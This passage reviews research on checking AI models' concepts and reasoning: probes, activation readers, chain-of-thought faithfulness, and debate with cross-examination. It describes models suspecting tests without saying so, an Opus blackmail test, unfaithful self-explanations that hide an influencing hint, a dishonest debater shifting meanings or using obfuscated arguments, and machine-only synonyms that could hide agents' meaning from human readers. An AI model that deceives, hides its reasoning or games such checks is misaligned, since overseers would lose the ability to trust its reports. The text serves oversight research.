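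*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar gap in reasoning about other minds. It compares how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to answer questions about the character's behaviour. On the SimpleToM benchmark, recognition was ahead by 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On OpenToM, the gap was never more than 8.5 points. Different prompting or other interventions closed part of the gap overall. A checker therefore can't estimate how well a model applies a concept by subtracting a fixed amount from its score on defining it, and has to test application separately for each concept.

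### How many cases are enough?

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how many questions it takes to identify an unknown concept. Here a concept is a set of cases, so the theory deals only with extension. A membership query asks whether one case belongs to the set. An equivalence query proposes a whole set and asks whether it is the right one. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a case that belongs to one set but not the other.

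Learning a concept through membership queries can be impractically slow. Suppose that n yes/no settings describe each case, so there are 2ⁿ cases, and that the concept contains exactly one of them, as when a secret password changes a model's behaviour. Angluin imagines an opponent who has not chosen that case in advance and answers "no" for as long as possible. Each "no" rules out only one case, so the questioner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries to rule out all the others, which is 1,023 queries for 10 settings and more than a billion for 30. A checker that doesn't know whether such a case exists must try the last one too.

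A questioner can need far fewer equivalence queries if it may propose any set. Angluin describes a strategy in which the questioner lists every concept that fits the answers so far and proposes the set of cases that more than half of them include. Any counterexample eliminates at least half of the list, so 1,000 possible concepts need at most 10 queries. If the concept contains only one special case among many, most of the listed concepts exclude any given case, so the questioner proposes the empty set and receives the special case as the counterexample.

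In the running example, A could propose "the tests pass and monitoring is on", and B could reply with an unmonitored release that it would still call safe. But B would have to compare A's proposal with its own concept correctly over every possible release. Angluin doubts that even a human expert could answer such queries reliably, and suggests testing random cases instead.

If two models disagree on a fraction ε of cases, the chance that they agree on all of q random cases is (1 − ε)^q. A and B disagree on 1 release in 200, so they will agree on all of 100 random releases with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement, A needs:

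0.995^q ≤ 0.05, so q ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

It therefore has to test 598 releases. For small ε, the number of tests is about 3/ε, so detecting a disagreement that occurs in one case in a million takes about three million tests.

This calculation holds only if the test cases resemble those the models will be given later. If the company starts releasing software at night, when monitoring is often off, A and B may disagree far more often than 1 time in 200. The models must also answer consistently. If B gives a stray answer on 1% of cases, 598 tests will produce about six disagreements even when the concepts match. A checker should put each disputed case to both models several times before concluding that their concepts differ.

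### Better cases

A checker can use far fewer cases if it chooses them well. Suppose 20 yes/no settings describe a release. A can start from a release that both models classify as safe and change one setting at a time, which takes 21 questions to each model. The verdicts differ when A switches monitoring off. This works for any difference that depends on a single setting. If a difference appears only when two settings change together, A needs another 190 questions to try every pair, and A can still miss a trigger that involves many settings. The method also fails if monitoring is not among the settings A listed.

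Another way to choose cases is to look for conflicts between values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used models to write over 300,000 requests in which two reasonable values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board stating that a move to the cloud will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The paper measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores across the twelve models, using whichever value had the larger standard deviation. The answers diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests.

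Models from different companies have different training and different rules, so most of that divergence is weak evidence of how they interpret any one principle. But five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which publishes a model specification, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Three of the twelve, including OpenAI's o3, judged whether the five models' answers complied with it. The judges found that all five answers broke the rules on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where the five models had strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues take these joint failures as a sign of faults in the specification, since five varied answers should normally include an acceptable one. They found principles that contradicted each other and others that were open to several readings.

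Deliberately chosen cases show that a difference exists but exaggerate how common it is. Berlin and Swanda (2026) corrected for this in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. For each of three kinds of harmful content, they took 200 real conversations that an automatic system had flagged and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. They weighted the results by how often each group occurs in normal use. A checker can do the same if the frequency of its chosen cases in normal use is known.

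### One text, several readings

Two models can still apply a word differently when given the same written definition, if that definition leaves room for interpretation. The three judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues all had the complete OpenAI specification, yet any two of them agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

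One disputed answer was a science curriculum for home-schooled children that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. The judge o3 found no false statements in it and accepted it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because the specification asks for factual accuracy and the omission was deliberate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

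To tell whether two models interpret a principle differently or are just inconsistent, a checker needs to know how often a single model changes its answer when asked again. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six models short principles and pairs of chatbot answers, and asked whether each principle applied and which answer it favoured. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. A single model judging the same cases twice gave the same judgement 80.5% of the time. Inconsistency therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the disagreement between models. Clifford and colleagues also had models rewrite the principles to make them less ambiguous, but this did not significantly improve agreement between models.

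Berlin and Swanda found that models agreed more when given much longer definitions. They compared one-paragraph definitions with documents that listed required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The document for harassment was more than 300 lines long. Using it instead of the paragraph reduced disagreements between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 about whether a conversation contained harassing content from 47.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 conversations. The largest reduction was 57-fold, between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 on whether anyone intended harassment. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Clifford and colleagues, because most ordinary conversations are plainly harmless and any two models will agree about them.

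Three leading models still had 191 disagreements across the three kinds of content. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most cases were ambiguous. The models cited different provisions, all of which were in the document. When the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus 4.6, it had usually reacted to a harmful keyword and ignored the exception that followed.

Models that agree when given a 300-line document interpret the document the same way, but they may still mean different things by "harassment" without it. The results with the short paragraph are probably a better guide to whether they do. For A and B, a written rule that mentions monitoring would be enough to prevent the unmonitored release, provided the rule is always in B's input.

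A checker can use disagreement between models to find the words that need such rules. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of the verdicts from a panel of models. A unanimous panel scores 0 bits, and an even split between two verdicts scores 1 bit. Berlin and Swanda point out that models from one company may share a bias, so a low score is reassuring only if the panel is varied.

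### Teaching the model a new word

The methods so far start from a word that the subject model already uses. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, instead taught a model a new word and asked the model what the word meant. They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and gave it an unrelated word's embedding (the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token). They then trained only this embedding. In the training examples, a question ended with a request for "a ~concept answer", where ~concept stands for the new token, and the response had some property, such as being a single sentence. The training requires access to the model's weights, but the questions afterwards require only its answers.

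When asked for synonyms of the word that stood for single-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One recipe for tiramisu read, after a short introduction, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's responses, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that seem unrelated to people but have similar effects on models. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so the shared association may reflect shared training. If two agents shared such a word, a person reading their messages could easily miss what it meant to them.

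Substituting a model's explanation for the new word and measuring the effect is called plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

score = (result − normal behaviour) / (training examples − normal behaviour)

Hewitt and colleagues tested single synonyms and longer descriptions. A stronger model wrote the descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the word. The table gives results for five of the seven concepts and the average across all seven.

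| Concept taught | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions usually worked well, but a description can score high without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to give random words, misspellings and incomplete sentences. It scored higher than the training examples because such responses count as wrong, even though gibberish differs from a fluent answer that contains a false fact. Some synonyms also seem to be left over from the word that training started from. The token for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The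 token for frequent use of "like" started with "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers cut the average response from 303 words to 53. The model's synonyms for it included "brief" and "succinct", but also "momentary" and "fleeting", which apply to time, not text. When asked about a word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes made up words, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect that these were attempts to produce the new token, which had never appeared in the responses the model was trained on.

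These experiments mostly concern the style of an answer. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work by Hewitt and colleagues, notes that nobody has yet established when models can explain what they have learned in this way, and that they may do worse on concepts less closely tied to particular words. "Safe to deploy" may be such a concept. A checker could train a new word in B on A's verdicts and ask B to explain it, but the explanation would depend on the examples. Hewitt and colleagues used 700 questions per concept. Among 700 random releases, only three or four would have passing tests and no monitoring. If B learned nothing from those few, its explanation of A's concept would describe its own concept instead.

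## What does a question asked out of context reveal about reasoning?

B's definition of "safe to deploy" and its verdicts on invented releases are evidence of what B generally means by the term, but a supervisor often also needs to know how B reached a particular verdict.

A context-free query is a question put to a model, or to one of its activations, outside the conversation in which the model used the concept. A checker can ask the same model in a new conversation, where its input includes nothing from the original. Or the checker can take a single activation from the original conversation and pass it to a reader model without the transcript. The reader's only information about the conversation is then what the activation contains, including traces of earlier text that attention moved into it. A follow-up question inside the original conversation, by contrast, keeps the whole exchange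 in the model's input.

| Query | Example for B | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | In a new conversation: "What makes a release safe to deploy?" | B's usual definition, not tailored to the argument in hand | Whether B used that definition in this case |
| Single activation | A reader model describes B's activation just before the verdict | What B represented at that point, including things it never wrote | Whether B's later layers used it, and what other tokens held |
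| Follow-up question | "Did it matter that monitoring was off?" | B's own account, with the whole conversation available | Whether B made up the account afterwards |

Suppose B has called a release "safe to deploy". The tests passed, monitoring was off, and the conversation included a note from the team lead asking for it to go out today. A asks a fresh copy of B what the phrase means, and the copy answers that the tests must pass. That answer is consistent with B's verdict, but B may have followed the lead's note without applying its concept of safety.

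A can investigate by rerunning the conversation with the note still in place but the tests failing. Removing the note instead wouldn't help, because B would approve a release with passing tests anyway. If B withholds the label when the tests fail, it was not simply following the note. If B still approves, the note was enough by itself. But the passing tests would have been enough too, so which of the two B originally acted on depends on what happened inside B, and A can't determine that from the reruns.

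### Asking a fresh copy

A fresh copy is useful mainly because it doesn't know which definition would help the original B's case. A can ask it for the definition in several wordings to see whether the answer is stable, and can give it test cases to learn how B generally applies the phrase. Some proposals for debates between AI systems let one side question an earlier copy of the other for the same reason. A can also compare the copy's definition with the one B gives at the end of the conversation. If the two differ by more than B's answers normally vary, the conversation has probably changed how B uses the phrase.

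Conversations can greatly change a model's answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety-related requests, had them debate with another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time, and changed its choice 40.6% of the time when asked for an action that implied a position, such as choosing a tool. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its stated positions (40.0% versus 24.9%). Asking a model for its definition at the end of a conversation may therefore not show that its verdicts have changed.

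Reading had smaller effects than debate. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The debates used safety requests that the models had disagreed about, so the debate rates would probably be lower for more settled questions.

### When the internal direction changes

The way a model represents a concept can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on activations from Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. Such a probe picks out a direction among the activations, and an answer scores as more "factual" the further its activation lies along that direction. For each question, they calculated:

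margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

They then added up the margins. A positive total means the direction mostly ranks true answers above false ones, and a negative total means the opposite.

A prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by two deliberately wrong answers, was enough to make the total negative. The direction may have been tracking only the answer the model was expected to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day examples included, so it had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

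Even the improved direction reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed scripts to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's answers changed too. After the chakra script, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95%.

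In a script where two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the direction flipped depending on which side was speaking. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed.

A checker might find a direction for "safe to deploy" using short descriptions of releases, each in its own conversation. After a long argument that small releases don't need monitoring, that direction could reverse for small releases and still work for large ones. Spot checks on large releases would then miss the reversal. Steering can fail in the same way. Pushing activations along a direction that normally made Gemma answer "yes" had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation but worked much as usual after the one about consciousness.

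Follow-up questions can change the representation again. Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakra script, in which the user asks the model to review the conversation and the model criticises its own answers. The margin for chakra questions moved considerably back towards normal but did not become positive. So if A asks B to reconsider a verdict, B may represent safety differently when it replies than it did when it gave the verdict. Lampinen and colleagues could not rule out that their test questions had shifted the representations they were measuring.

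### A follow-up question or an activation?

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without mentioning it. They used a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. They argue that reading activations this way has two advantages over asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. A follow-up question lets a model go back over the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined while responding, and it relies on the model to answer honestly.

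The describing model has only one activation, so it has less to draw new inferences from. Its training also rewards it for describing the activation accurately, whether or not the subject model would disclose its contents. In the running example, asking B whether it mattered that monitoring was off might lead B to consider monitoring for the first time. B could then reply that it had judged the risk to be acceptable. That reply would be a confabulation, a fluent but false statement about its own input or internal state.

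*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model's explanation of its own answer is a separate, later computation, which isn't guaranteed to use whatever drove the decision. An explanation that omits a factor also doesn't show whether this computation used it. Suppose that switching monitoring off changes a model's verdict, but its explanation never mentions monitoring. The computation behind the explanation may have ignored monitoring or used the information without naming it, and the transcript would look the same either way.

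The argument for reading activations has weaknesses too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their point about new inferences speculation and acknowledge that the describing model could infer more than the activation contains. They did find that making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce signs of suspicion in the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an internal state that only recorded how artificial a prompt looked would respond in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

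A single activation may also lack information that is spread over many tokens. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from 50 random tokens of each response and checked whether any of the activations' descriptions mentioned a test. This method detected awareness of the test less often than Claude expressed it in writing. Descriptions omitted the test even at tokens next to Claude's written remark about it.

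Two other studies compared reading activations from one token with reading them from many. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from activations partway through their written reasoning. Probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains reader models to answer questions about activations, also reports better results with all the tokens of a prompt than with one, except in a game where the reader had to find a secret word. If B works through a long checklist, the activation just before its verdict might hold little more than the conclusion.

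Sometimes the activation does contain the reason, but the description leaves it out. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. Denamganaï ran the same questions without the hint to check whether it had changed the answer. For comparison, other prompts had a hint pointing to the answer the model would have given anyway. These transcripts look like the ones where the hint changed the answer, since both show a hint naming a letter and then that letter as the answer.

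A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly tell them apart. Given one case of each kind from a standard set of exam questions, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 87% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 50% by guessing. But none of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. Denamganaï compared nine token positions on Qwen and chose the one where the probe worked best, so the descriptions might mention the hint at some other position. The probe also had to learn from cases where the reruns had already supplied the right answer.

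### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

Self-explanations can still be useful if they help another model predict what the subject will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, whose record differed in at most two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

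gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. Across seven datasets and 7,000 pairs of cases, the average gain ranged from 11.0% for the worst model to 36.5% for the best.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, had written for the same answer. The original model's own explanations were consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged information about themselves, which an outsider could not get from their inputs and outputs. But the difference was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7%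 with the replacements, so an outsider's explanation gave almost nine tenths of the gain. The outside models had also only explained answers that they gave themselves. A model that had studied many of the original model's past answers might do better, so the extra information may not be privileged.

The averages include some serious failures. The gain was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the subject model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

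A can test B this way without access to B's internal states. If B explains a verdict by saying that all the tests passed, A can predict that B will also approve another release with passing tests, and then check. But the prediction might come true even if B had followed the team lead's note in the first case. The explanation would then describe B's general disposition well but give the wrong reason for that verdict.

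A checker can test this more directly by changing one factor in the prompt, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the new explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the factor when the factor changed the decision and leaves it out otherwise. For example, A might add the lead's note to a release with failing tests. If the note changes B's decision from rejection to approval but B's explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful.

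Models are less reliable when they have to suggest the change themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models what small change to an input would alter their answer. The models tended to suggest changes so large that the answer was bound to be different, and did not try to predict their own behaviour unless prompted to. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better. When prompted to base their suggestions on a rationale, the models made suggestions that looked more like people's but changed the models' decisions less reliably.

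### Does written reasoning match the reasons that acted?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a later explanation, this text can affect the answer, but it may not. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), faithful reasoning must consist of steps that affect the conclusion. If we can replace a statement with its opposite and get the same answer, the statement was irrelevant. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adds a completeness requirement, that anything in the prompt that affects the answer should do so through the written reasoning. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates this requirement.

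Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether individual reasoning steps affect a model's final answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. It then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The mathematics errors were changed numbers or operations, while the others were false statements in words, but this doesn't explain the difference between tasks. Verbal errors led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, and changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on harder arithmetic.

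When a model answers correctly after a planted error, it may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have detected the error and corrected it. On school mathematics, though, Gemma openly corrected itself in only 1.6% of cases and usually continued as if the error were not there.

Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly required recall, their probes could identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text revealed DeepSeek-R1's answer at about the same rate, while for GPT-OSS the difference between easy and hard questions was smaller. Stopping the models once a probe was confident shortened their responses by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with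 similar accuracy. However, some of the text did reflect changes inside the models. Passages where a model backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probes also detected a large change in confidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

If a release description states plainly that the tests passed and monitoring is off, B may settle on a verdict before it writes anything. Its written reasoning is more likely to matter if B has to work out from several configuration files whether the monitoring covers a new service. A could test this by changing B's sentence "the monitoring covers this service" to its opposite and letting B continue. If the verdict changed, A would know that the verdict depended on that sentence, but the lead's note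 could still have influenced B without appearing in the written reasoning.

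## Can cross-examination stop a model from shifting its definitions?

If A waits until the end of a conversation to ask what B meant by "safe to deploy", B can choose whichever definition best fits what it has already said. The risk is greater when B is trying to win an argument. Researchers have studied this problem in debate, a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

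*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a basic game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either model, picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the debate stops, not compare every destination. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

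### One phrase, two meanings

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI used human debaters to look for ways a dishonest debater could win (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). The debaters argued over a tricky physics question that they understood but the judges did not. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. At first, the dishonest debater often won by dodging questions. The team then made both sides break their arguments into short claims and narrow the debate to one disputed claim at a time, but the dishonest debater could still change what a claim meant.

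B could use the same trick to argue for releasing software overnight:

1. This release is safe to deploy.
2. If a release is safe to deploy, engineers will see any failure.
3. Therefore, engineers will see any failure of this release.

If an opponent challenges line 1, B can say that "safe to deploy" only means that the tests pass, which they do. If the opponent challenges line 2, B can say that being safe to deploy also requires monitoring. No single meaning makes both lines true, but B only has to defend the one the opponent challenges.

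In one of the physics debates, a debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement stays the same, or just the remaining ice, whose displacement increases. The opponent could ask which was meant, but "displacement" was ambiguous too, and each clarification used up some of the judge's attention. The judge couldn't just penalise vagueness, because the 250-character limit on each argument made honest debaters vague too.

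### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination, which works as follows:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent writes a question about the statement, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers at the same length. It has seen the debate only up to its own statement, so it doesn't know which claim the opponent plans to attack.
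4. The opponent can put the question to several such copies, perhaps ten, which can't communicate with each other. It then chooses an answer to quote to the judge.

The write-up illustrates this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It supports the claim by saying there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It can defend the first count with 2, 3 and 5, and the second with 5 and 7. The total is wrong because it includes 5 twice.

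Before choosing a target, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater attacks the claim that the range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead, because the two ranges would overlap. If different copies gave different answers, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction.

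A copy might also refuse to choose a meaning. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the opponent rephrase the question and, if the copy still refuses, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. They acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Cross-examination leaves the earlier part of the argument in the copy's input, unlike a context-free query. The copy can still pick a definition that suits its argument, but it has to do so before it knows which point the opponent will attack. A could also question B this way outside a debate, by giving a new instance of B the conversation up to the verdict and asking what "safe to deploy" means there. A needs only output access to do this, but it must have the same version of B and everything in B's original input, and another company may not provide these.

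### Replacing the copies with people

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team devised two substitutes. One was backtracking. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters returned to the statement in question, agreed on what it meant and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep backtracking forever.

The other used teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. Suppose Ann suspects that her opponent, Ben, has tailored an answer to the later debate. Ben's teammate comes in, reads the debate only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Ann's teammate then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one Ben's teammate gave. If the guess is right, Ann's team wins. Ben can protect himself by writing notes about what he means, which his teammate can see but the judge can't.

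The team had not tested this version when it published the write-up. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so a team that expected to lose could improve its chances with a baseless challenge. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a simpler version in which the cross-examination questions go to the teammate, who has read only the earlier part of the debate.

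### From PSPACE to NEXP

We can use complexity theory to measure how much cross-examination adds to debate. Suppose the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without cross-examination, debate can then settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

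Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a number with n binary digits. A debater states the total for the whole range and for each half. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent points to that half. The debater splits it in two, and they repeat the process until one number remains, which the judge can check. For n = 100, the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers, but the debate takes about 100 rounds.

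Debaters can check a long computation in a similar way by stating what is in the computer's memory at the halfway point. But if the memory is too large for the judge to read, the debater can only describe it loosely. One reading of the description may fit the first half of the computation and another may fit the second half, so the opponent can't show that either half contains the error.

With cross-examination, the opponent can ask saved copies about any single digit in the memory. The copies don't know which half is under attack, so they can answer consistently only by sticking to one version of the memory. The opponent can then trace the error to a single step that is small enough for the judge to check. If the debater now changes a digit, the opponent asks the copies about it again. If each copy independently gives the original value at least half the time, the chance that at least one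 of ten does so is at least:

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

This extends debate to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE and is widely believed to be larger. The proof may be exponentially long, but the judge reads only a tiny part of it.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". Real debaters have limited computing power, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that it remains unclear whether debate works with such debaters. Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic in their 2020 update. They argue that if the debaters also run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much more modest class called MA, which are roughly those whose entire proof a debater could write out for a checker to verify.

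Training may also be unstable. A debater's copies need to agree with each other while staying unpredictable to the opponent, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think the game has no equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies the teams use, at least one team could gain by switching.

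### Consistent but wrong

Cross-examination gives the opponent a fixed claim to attack, but the claim may be false even if every copy of the model repeats it. If the model always says that "safe to deploy" means the tests pass, the opponent still has to notice that nobody will see a failure when monitoring is off, and convince the judge that this matters.

An opponent that is also a copy of B probably won't notice, because it has the same concept. The rules also tell the judge to accept any claim that both debaters agree on, so the judge would approve an unmonitored release even though B had used its words consistently throughout the debate. A debater with A's concept would object, which is a reason to use models with different training. But the argument for NEXP assumes that each debater can predict how the other's copies will answer, which is more plausible when both debaters are the same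 model.

Letting the opponent choose which answer to quote can also hurt an honest model. If a model misstates its definition 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one of ten copies will misstate it. The judge should therefore see all ten answers. Even if the answers all agree, they show only which definition B will commit to, not how B reached its verdict.

### Errors that neither side can find

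Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could also win without relying on ambiguity by using an obfuscated argument, a long argument with an error that neither side can locate. Their simplest example involves RSA-2048, a huge number that computers can quickly show is not prime but can't feasibly factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If it challenges one at random, the debater splits that range in two and the opponent faces the same choice again.

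Cross-examination doesn't help here, because both claims are clear and the debater can answer every question about them consistently. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. A long, correct argument looks much the same to the judge, because each step examined holds up while the other side insists there is a mistake somewhere.

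A judge might learn to distrust this argument about factors because it looks so different from an honest proof. But Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and those were harder to tell from honest ones.

### What later debate methods keep

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still describes cross-examination in nearly its original form. A debater can erase its opponent's memory of the current debate, ask the opponent whether a proposition is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. The paper lists obfuscated arguments as an open problem.

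*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem by changing the roles. A prover splits its argument into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If one of 1,000 parts is false and neither side knows which, the estimator gives each part a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover will almost certainly pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so it gains almost nothing by hiding an error.

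This protection comes at the cost of rejecting some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one part changes

Here ρ should be small. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4. A proof with 1,000 steps, all of them essential, has a ρ of 1,000. An early version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem that the researchers later corrected.

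This design keeps one element of cross-examination. In the last round, the prover supplies the evidence for the judge "with no other debate context", so it can't tailor the evidence to how the debate has gone.

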